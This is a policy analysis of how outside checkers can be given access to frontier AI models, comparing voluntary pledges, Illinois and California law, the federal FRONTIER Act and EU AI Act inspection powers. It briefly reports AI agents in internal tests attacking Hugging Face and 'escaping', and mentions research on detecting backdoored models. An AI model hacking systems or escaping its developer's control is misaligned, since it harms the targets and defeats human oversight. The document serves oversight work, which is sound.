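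All of these mainly protect the buyer. A rule requiring suppliers to let outsiders test whether their models endanger other people, in an enclave or anywhere else, still seems to be only a proposal. No large buyer appears to have required a frontier developer to use a secure exchange.

An agency could begin with one contract. The tender would state the claim to be checked and the confidence required, and would require the supplier to show that the checker had tested the version on sale. It would also let the agency suspend payment if the supplier ended the checker's access or changed the model without a new check. The agency should allow time for the first checks, or it might have to switch off software that its staff rely on.

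The agency's main difficulty is that a developer can decline the contract. In the earlier example, a developer expected to lose $2 million by accepting a check. One agency offering a contract worth $500,000 in profit couldn't persuade it to accept, but five agencies using the same clause could, because together they would put $2.5 million at stake. Large companies such as banks and hospital groups could adopt the clause too. They have lawyers and engineers who can evaluate an audit report, and smaller customers could copy their terms.

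Insurers could offer discounts to customers whose AI models have passed a certain check. Suppose an insurer thinks a hospital group has a 1 percent chance each year of a $50 million claim caused by its AI model, or 0.6 percent if the model has passed the check. The expected cost of claims is $500,000 a year without the check and $300,000 with it, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to $200,000. If the check costs $3 million, the expected savings from 15 such customers would cover it within a year. These figures are illustrative, and insurers don't yet have the record of claims they would need to estimate real ones. The discount would reflect only the claims the hospital group might face, not the harm a criminal could do to others with the same model.

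### The case for staying voluntary

Speed is the most obvious advantage of voluntary arrangements. Anthropic named an evaluator within a week of its pledge and OpenAI signed four contracts within ten weeks, much faster than most legislatures work. Voluntary arrangements are also easy to change. OpenAI's four evaluators are studying different things by different methods, and if one method proves useless, nobody has to amend a statute to drop it.

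Making rules too early is also risky. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If a law fixed today's tests in place, companies could keep passing them for years after the tests had stopped measuring anything useful. Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, helped draft language for the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on outside verification. Even he told CNBC that working with evaluators voluntarily is "a muscle worth developing in the interim", though he expects companies to find it very difficult without the government.

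The worry about premature rules is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a much weaker reason not to guarantee checkers a minimum period of access or a right to publish, because they will need both whatever tests they use.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, argues that safety is each company's own responsibility and that a company without confidence in a product shouldn't release it, ITPro reports. That is sensible advice about products, but withholding a model from customers did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that carried it out were running in an internal test, and some of them used a model that OpenAI had not released.

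The biggest problem with relying on promises is that developers have more bargaining power than evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. An evaluator that holds out for better access may lose the work to one that doesn't. Voluntary arrangements are therefore useful for finding out which terms work, provided that companies publish them, but they are a poor way to get a developer to accept terms it objects to.

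### Signs of a failing promise

Companies seldom announce that they are abandoning a promise, and often keep its wording while changing what it means. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, and a year later Altman reaffirmed the figure. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* points out that the original pledge was for one particular team, whose leaders had since left. One of them, Jan Leike, claimed that the company had not kept its commitment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. No outside checker measured the computing, so the public couldn't tell who was right.

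A company can also replace a strong promise with a weaker one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. thezvi writes that OpenAI is plausibly keeping those commitments but didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has a grievance, but the limits in the agreements support his claim.

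Outsiders can watch whether OpenAI follows through on several plans. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. A broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Apollo's reports are supposed to list the questions it couldn't assess. If the second Transluce assessment is delayed, or goes ahead with no more access than the first, OpenAI probably never meant its pilot as a step towards employee-like access.

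## Writing a legal duty: state and federal law in the United States

A developer can withdraw a promise or turn down a customer's contract, but it can't lawfully ignore a statute. By late 2026, three American states had laws on the most advanced AI models. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, starting in 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would impose a stricter duty nationwide and block most state laws on the subject. Neither the state laws nor the bill requires a secure exchange, although the Illinois law and the bill would allow one.

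### What a duty has to settle

A law requiring AI developers to accept outside checks must specify which developers it covers, what the outside verifiers check and when, and what access they get. It must also specify how both sides' secrets are protected, who receives the findings, and what happens to a developer that refuses.

A law can fail even if its drafters get most of these right. Heavy penalties don't apply to a dangerous developer whose revenue is below the law's threshold. A broad right of access achieves little if the developer can delete the auditor's conclusions before officials read them. An annual audit might come too late, eleven months after a model goes on sale.

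### Published plans in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish safety frameworks, report certain serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Both states require developers to write plans for severe risks and update them every year, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their plans.

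Unlike Illinois, neither state requires an annual independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out, so their laws have no wording on an auditor's access or confidentiality to compare with the Illinois text. A developer can still arrange a secure exchange voluntarily, as Google did in summer 2026. But if a developer published a false account of its safeguards, the state would probably learn about it from a whistleblower or an accident.

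*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a first step. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws. But that evidence comes from the companies those laws would restrain, so legislators can't rely on it much until outsiders can check it. The Carnegie report accepts that California will have to strengthen its system of evaluation.

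### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the act's annual audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Some duties begin in 2027, but the requirements for safety plans and audits start on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

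The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Because of the revenue test, a company that doesn't prioritise sales, such as Safe Superintelligence, could train a very powerful model without ever having to be audited.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main section, including whether it has followed its own safety plan. The plan must cover ten subjects, such as the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models used only in-house. Akerman compares the Act to securities law, because it requires disclosure without letting the state decide which models are acceptable. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a weak plan.

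The Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If a developer claims that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor could reasonably argue that checking the claim requires testing the model. It is unclear whether the developer would have to allow the test.

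Under the access clause in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version printed after the first chamber's vote), the auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the developer has published. "Materials" certainly covers documents and test records, but a developer could argue that it doesn't cover the model itself or interviews with staff.

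The same clause lets the developer "impose security protocols" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Its examples are a duty of confidentiality, "on-premise review", and limits on what the auditor may write down, copy or take away. These describe a supervised room, but the list is open-ended, so a developer could also insist on an enclave. The auditor has no matching right, and the Act doesn't require a secure environment. If the auditor wanted an enclave to hide its test questions, the developer could refuse and offer only its ordinary interface.

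The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the Act gives them no clear right to the full report. The developer must explain the nature of its redactions and keep the deleted text for five years. The attorney general could perhaps obtain that text in a lawsuit, but would find it hard to decide whether to sue without having read it.

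A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The developer in the earlier example, which expected to lose $2 million by accepting a check, would save money by refusing in the first year even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. In later years, complying would be cheaper only if the chance of paying the full $3 million were above two in three. Many companies would comply anyway, to protect their reputations or because it is the law. The Act doesn't list refusing access as a separate violation, so the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without proper access isn't the audit the Act requires.

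### California's expert group

California may soon go further than Illinois. On September 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. It required officials to speed up SB 813 and AB 1405, two new laws on AI auditors, and to recommend stronger safety laws by November 16 with the help of outside experts. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the ideas they had to consider, including outside verification of safety plans and risk reports, an emergency shutoff for dangerous models, and a requirement that frontier companies embed a designated verification organization "onsite in their labs". The order itself did not impose any of these measures on companies.

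Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists the experts as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Goldman once worked at Google and Twitter. Hadfield and Reich are professors who study how to govern AI, and Nelson is a former acting head of the White House science office. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on the deadline, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

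It mainly recommends that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously with sufficient access to their models, and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would consider assigning verifiers itself instead of letting companies hire them. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

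Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters' list mentions a duty to place verifiers on site, although the order had included a question about one. The summary, in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), does call for independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. Such testing would be hard to do entirely from outside, so the proposal could still lead to embedding.

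Giving regulators unredacted findings would correct the worst weakness of the Illinois audit. But the recommendations have no force until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Whoever drafts the bill will have to define "sufficient access" and could include a right to use a secure environment.

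### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft also covered subjects such as the workforce and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labor. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists three sponsors from each party. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

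The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same computing threshold as Illinois and divides developers into two tiers. A large developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety plan, similar to Illinois's. A very large developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire a verification organization, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge continuously whether its plan and safeguards are good enough. The verifier's review would include models used only in-house, and it would report at least every six months. Commerce could order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model.

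Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It is strange to ask a safety tester to decide this, because the tester would also have to estimate the benefits. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model passes.

The access clause is much stronger than the one in Illinois. A very large developer would have to give the verifier "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information the verifier reasonably needs. The developer could impose security protocols, but only ones "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". The verifier's report would also have to describe any material limit on its access, so readers would know if a developer had used security as an excuse to restrict it.

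The bill doesn't mention enclaves, but it offers two ways to bring them in. Commerce would write minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a secure environment for certain tests. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to submit a plan describing their methods and technologies, which could include secure exchanges. A rule from Commerce would work better, because a developer that disliked one verifier's plan could hire another.

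Verifiers would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. Officials could read the full version, and if they thought the developer had removed too much from the public copy, Commerce would review the redactions. The bill is less clear about the annual audit. One subsection gives Commerce a redacted copy, but another requires developers to send Commerce the unredacted version of anything they redact.

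Refusing access could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so 30 days of refusal could cost $30 million. The developer in the earlier example would comply if it thought there was at least a one in fifteen chance of paying that much. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use.

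| Law or bill | Outside check | Access | Security rules | Who gets the findings | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No annual audit | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act and the developer's plan, yearly from 2028 | Necessary "materials" | Developer may impose them | Developer; redacted copy to the state and the public | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
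| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Compliance with the developer's plan, yearly | Materials, records, staff and systems | Developer may impose them | Developer; redacted copy to the public; Commerce's copy unclear | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Whether the plan and safeguards are good enough, continuously | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, on request | Only narrow ones | Commerce and the developer together; redacted copy to the public | $1 million a day |

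### Whether federal law would displace state law

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any rule on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers." The ban expressly covers rules that make developers give auditors access to models, weights, training data or code. It would probably end the Illinois audit and block most of what California's experts proposed.

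The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean any obligation that goes beyond the federal ones, which would override existing state laws too. But if it means only obligations created after the federal law passes, the Illinois audit might remain in force. The ban covers enforcing state rules as well as adopting them, which suggests the broader reading, but a court would probably have to decide.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A developer shouldn't have to undergo fifty slightly different audits of the same model. But Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard already. Illinois's Act also addresses duplicate audits by letting a developer comply through a designated federal law, if the federal audit is substantially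 equivalent or stricter. One audit could therefore satisfy both governments without Congress displacing state law.

The bill's timing is a bigger problem. The June draft had a three-year preemption clause, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the bill's ban on state rules has no end date. The ban would also take effect immediately, while large developers would get a year to publish their federal safety plans and hire auditors. If the bill became law in mid-2027 and displaced existing state laws, California's disclosure duties would lapse a year before the federal ones began. The first verifications of very large developers could come even later, because Commerce would have to write rules and license a verifier beforehand.

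States would keep control of their own purchasing, so California could still require every company that sells AI to its agencies to undergo a check in a secure environment. Newsom wants Congress to treat the state's framework as "a floor, not a ceiling". A reasonable compromise would be for federal law to displace a state duty only once an equivalent federal duty is in force.

### Objections to a mandate

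Critics of mandatory checks doubt that evaluators know enough to carry them out. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise, and that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a model. This objection applies to the Illinois Act because it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and no such standards are well established for frontier AI. A cautious auditor might check only paperwork. The FRONTIER Act handles the problem better by letting verifiers propose their own methods and requiring Commerce to revoke their licences if technology makes those methods obsolete. That would work only if Commerce employed people who could recognise when this had happened.

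Audit fees alone are not a serious burden on developers as large as those that Illinois and the federal bill cover. Brundage and colleagues put a limited-assurance audit at $300,000 to $600,000, which is at most 0.12 percent of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers. A large developer under the federal bill spends an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, so a $1 million audit would be at most about 0.3 percent of that. Staff time and delayed releases would cost more, and a developer that has to undergo overlapping checks has a fair complaint.

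Leaks are a more serious worry. Every auditor who sees a developer's secrets is another person a rival or foreign spy could approach, and a small auditing firm may be easier to break into than the developer. The usual reply is that the developer can keep the material on its premises and control what auditors take away. Enclaves are a better answer because the checker never holds the weights. They don't help with interviews or open-ended research, though, so a mandate would still involve some risk. Both Illinois and the federal bill at least exempt reports to officials from freedom of information requests.

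The other common objection is that mandates favour incumbents, since a company with hundreds of lawyers can comply with new rules more easily than a start-up can. The revenue and spending thresholds are meant to prevent this, and they do protect ordinary start-ups. But the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act create a different problem, because Commerce can raise them but never lower them.

Bucknall and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic improvement that halves computing needs about every eight months. If that rate continues, in two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. The law would not cover the new model, even though it would be just as capable. Protecting newcomers is sensible, but a newcomer with a dangerous model should still have to let someone test it.

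### A model clause

A legislature that wanted to require secure exchanges could start from this text.

1. This section applies to any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, whatever its revenue. The regulator may raise or lower either figure.
2. Before the developer releases such a model or puts it to wide use inside the company, and every year after that, a licensed checker shall test the claims about catastrophic risk that the regulator has listed.
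3. The developer shall give the checker prompt access to the models, records, systems and staff that the test reasonably requires, including versions of the model without safeguards.
4. If an agreed program can carry out the test, either party may require the use of a certified secure environment. The certificate must confirm that the environment protects each party's secrets from the other party and from the host.
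5. If no certified environment can hold the model, the parties shall use the most secure setting that still lets the checker reach the confidence the regulator requires. The regulator shall review every such exception within a year.
6. The checker shall send its full findings to the developer and the regulator at the same time. It shall publish them within 30 days, leaving out only what would expose a genuine secret or endanger the public. The regulator shall settle any dispute over what to leave out.
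7. A developer that refuses access, delays it without good reason or ends a test early shall pay up to $1 million for each day that it does so, and may not release the model until the checker has finished. If the developer has cooperated and the checker has not finished within 30 working days, the developer may release the model.

The clause uses spending to determine which developers it covers, because a revenue test would miss a company that has a powerful model but sells nothing. The spending test still exempts universities and most start-ups. The regulator can lower the spending thresholds if dangerous models become cheap to train.

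The regulator chooses which claims are checked, so the developer can't limit the test to flattering questions and the legislature doesn't have to amend the law when a new danger appears. The checker chooses the test and doesn't have to estimate the model's benefits. The clause requires a check before wide internal use because a company can cause harm with a model it never sells. That check would still come too late for an accident during early testing.

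The access wording names models and staff to avoid the argument over "materials" in Illinois. It includes versions without safeguards because a checker can't otherwise find out what the model would do for someone who had removed the safeguards.

Either party can insist on the secure environment, whereas Illinois leaves security measures to the developer. A biology institute could use this right to hide its questions, and a developer could use it to protect its weights. The right applies only when a program can do the work, so a developer can't use it to keep a checker away from documents and interviews. Certification has to cover the host because the developer may be the host, as Google was.

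The fallback is necessary because no public trial has put one of the largest models in an enclave. Without the fallback, a developer could train a model too big for any certified environment and claim that the duty was impossible to perform. Developers could make the same claim if a newly discovered chip flaw forced the certifier to suspend every certificate. The yearly review gives developers and the regulator a reason to build something better than the fallback.

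Sending the findings to the regulator and the developer together follows the FRONTIER Act and prevents the developer from editing the regulator's copy. The checker publishes the report itself because a developer has an incentive to delay publishing bad news. The regulator has to settle disputes over secrecy because it is the only party besides the checker and the developer that has seen the full report.

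The ban on release puts pressure on developers with products to sell, and the daily fine does the same for developers without any. The 30-day limit allows for the 20 working days an evaluation often takes, plus about two weeks to review code and set up the environment. It also stops a slow checker from holding up a cooperative developer's safe model indefinitely.

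## Giving public authorities access: the European Union and the United Kingdom

A legislature could give the right of access to a public authority instead of a licensed private checker. The authority would test models itself or appoint experts to do so. It has no clients to lose by being strict, and it can inspect one worrying model without ordering a check of every model. But it needs experts of its own, and developers may be wary of opening their systems to a body that can also fine them.

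Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to inspect the most advanced AI models on the European market. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the same kind of model but has no legal powers.

### What the Commission can demand

The power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model for either of two reasons. The first is to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. An investigation of this kind would most likely follow an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a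 group of independent experts, but the AI Office doesn't have to wait for one. In both cases it must first consult a board of national representatives.

The Act mentions access through the developer's interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights, so a developer could have argued that they weren't covered, much as one might argue over "materials" in Illinois. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, settles most of that argument. The access it lists includes the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The European Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Altman promised evaluators similar access, but no law required him to provide it.

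In each request, the Commission must give its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. It can also set a minimum speed at which the model must respond. At OpenAI, METR's investigators could send queries unusually fast only because the company allowed it.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes how evaluators with such access could look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, by measuring how sensitive the model's outputs are to small changes in its inputs or weights. They could also compare a model's safety before and after further training. Some of this work needs only what the paper calls "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process they like on a model but can't copy its weights. A secure exchange offers something close to that. The regulation requires the Commission to specify the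 technical means of access, and although it doesn't mention enclaves, the Commission could specify one.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, choosing them from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through an ordinary tender. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may remove the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert is unqualified or not independent. Huawei had more influence over the audit of Britain's evaluation centre, because a Huawei executive had to agree to the choice of auditor. The panel's rules, published on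 EUR-Lex, also call for "adequate remuneration" when members work for the AI Office, so they don't need the developer's money.

### Whose secrets the rules protect

The Commission may order a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This strongly protects secret test questions, and neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. But the Commission would find it hard to confirm that a developer had switched off every log. With an enclave, the evaluators could check the attestation instead of relying on the developer's assurance.

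The European Commission's *Recital 167* also says that everyone who applies the Act should protect a developer's trade secrets and confidential business information. Outside experts must promise confidentiality, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

A 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs argued that the Act protects companies too much. Regulators have to show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", while a company can often obstruct access just by asserting that something is confidential. The July 2026 regulation partly addresses this. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify its confidentiality claims document by document, and may treat anything the company fails to justify as not confidential. Article 92 contains no exception for trade secrets. A company could still delay access by disputing whether the access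 requested is "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", as the regulation requires.

A checker's secrets are less secure once the Commission starts proceedings for a fine, because the accused developer then has a right to see the evidence. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the Commission's documents without redactions, though they must keep the contents confidential. The right doesn't cover internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, but it might cover test questions that another institute supplied. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, but an institute would be wise to settle whether this applies to its dangerous biology questions before lending them.

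### The cost of refusing

A developer that refuses access, intentionally or through negligence, can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If that company expected a check to cost it €2 million, it would save money by accepting if it thought the chance of paying the maximum fine was above 1 in 300. For a small developer with the same expected cost and a maximum fine of €15 million, the chance would have to be above about 13 percent.

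Fines take time because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If a model is dangerous now, other powers matter more. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The July regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases, which let the Commission keep a model off the market on initial evidence that the developer has broken the law, even before opening formal proceedings.

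### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Commission doesn't have to do all the checking itself. In July 2025 it released a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, for instance to the model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

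A developer doesn't need an evaluator if its model is comparably safe to one that has already proved safe, or if it can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exemption resembles a proposal in Soder and Oueslati's *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025) to make outside assessment the default unless a four-week search found nobody qualified. The proposal was meant to allow for a shortage of evaluators while giving new ones some confidence that there would be work. That is a sensible compromise, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no careful evaluator would accept and then reporting that it had found nobody. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms as well as the list of evaluators the developer approached.

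Soder and Oueslati also point out that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. Their better argument is that a required assessment would give small companies that build products on a large developer's model information they could not negotiate for themselves. A car maker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up has to take the model on the developer's terms.

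The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one that has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and is free from the developer's control in reaching its conclusions. A large consulting firm that earned a small share of its income from a contract with the developer could probably meet this definition, although the Commission would have to weigh that contract before appointing the firm as its own expert. The details may become stricter, since the Commission has invited specialists to a workshop on qualifications and independence for external evaluators.

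The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed commitment to use outside experts is in the Code. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A developer that hasn't signed could try to show that it complies in some other way. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called the use of outside experts an obligation of the Act itself for very capable models, which slightly overstates what the Act requires.

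### What the Commission has done since August

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the European Commission's new powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI, and the Commission has used the mildest of them.

The European Commission had some contact with the companies before its powers began. On the eve of their start, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before making them public (Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026)). Formal action started on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information. One covered safety, security, monitoring and the use of independent external evaluations. The other, sent to more than 30 companies,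 covered copyright and training data. The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). It gave no details. The design will matter because a government system that held several companies' model weights would be a major target for spies. Building it around enclaves would reduce the risk of theft.

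On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. That deadline is not much use if companies don't know what their agents are doing, which Virkkunen said is sometimes the case.

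On November 24, the Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic to its requests for information, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. So four months after gaining the right to demand access to a model, the Commission had apparently not used it on the two companies it was most worried about.

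The Commission calls informal talks its first tool, and investigations normally start with written questions, so starting this way isn't necessarily a failure. Written questions can also be a legal step towards an evaluation, because the Commission can evaluate a model for compliance only after finding the developer's information insufficient. But the developer writes the answers, and Article 92 is meant to let the Commission check them.

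The planned proceedings may also show how early in a model's life the law applies. The Act has exemptions for research, and the summer's accidents happened in internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the accidents as failures to assess risk during research. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers arising from development. If the courts rejected the view that this duty covers internal tests, the EU's right of access would be much weaker for models that companies use only in-house.

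Politics could also slow the Commission down. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and both developers are American.

### Access to platform data as a template

The Digital Services Act, an older EU law that regulates online platforms, provides a model for admitting researchers who don't work for the regulator. Article 40 lets them study data that the largest platforms and search engines hold privately. A request goes through five steps.

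1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. The application must show a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, the source of the funding, the ability to keep data secure and the reason the project needs the data. The project has to concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures taken against them.
2. If the application is good enough, the regulator in the platform's home country grants the researcher "vetted" status and sends the platform a reasoned request.
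3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may say that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information. It must then propose another way to meet the request.
4. The regulator decides on the objection within another 15 days.
5. The researcher uses the data and publishes the results free of charge. For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a workspace whose operator controls what users can view, copy and take away.

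The detailed rules took effect only on October 29, 2025, so this route has a short record. The best evidence of how platforms respond comes from a simpler part of Article 40, which covers publicly visible platform data. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get such data. In December, more than two years after the duty began to apply to the largest platforms, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. If companies resist sharing posts that are already public, AI developers will probably resist more strongly when asked for access to their weights.

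| Part of the platform rules | Would it work for model weights? |
|---|---|
| A regulator vets the researcher and the request | Yes, with stricter vetting, since foreign intelligence services would want the weights |
| A company that objects must offer an alternative | Yes; a developer could offer an enclave instead of a supervised room |
| Researchers can work in a secure environment | Yes, if it can hold the model and hide the researchers' questions from the host |
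| Researchers can sometimes receive a copy of the data | No; the developer could never be sure of getting every copy back |
| Researchers publish their results | Yes for findings, but not for secret questions or hazardous answers |

The part of Article 40 most worth copying is the duty to offer an alternative. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that called a request too dangerous would have to propose a safer way for the researcher to get the same answer, and the regulator would judge the proposal. Article 40's biggest gap is that it protects the platform's secrets and its users' privacy but does little to protect a researcher whose questions are secret. A workspace run by the platform would suit many social scientists but would be useless for a confidential weapons test.

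Running a large model also takes much more computing than analysing most sets of posts, so a similar law for AI would have to specify who supplies the chips. The AI Act gives independent researchers no right of this kind. An academic can use the Commission's access to a model only if the Commission appoints them as an expert.

### Britain's access by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has to ask developers for access, and they can refuse. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the Starmer government never passed it.

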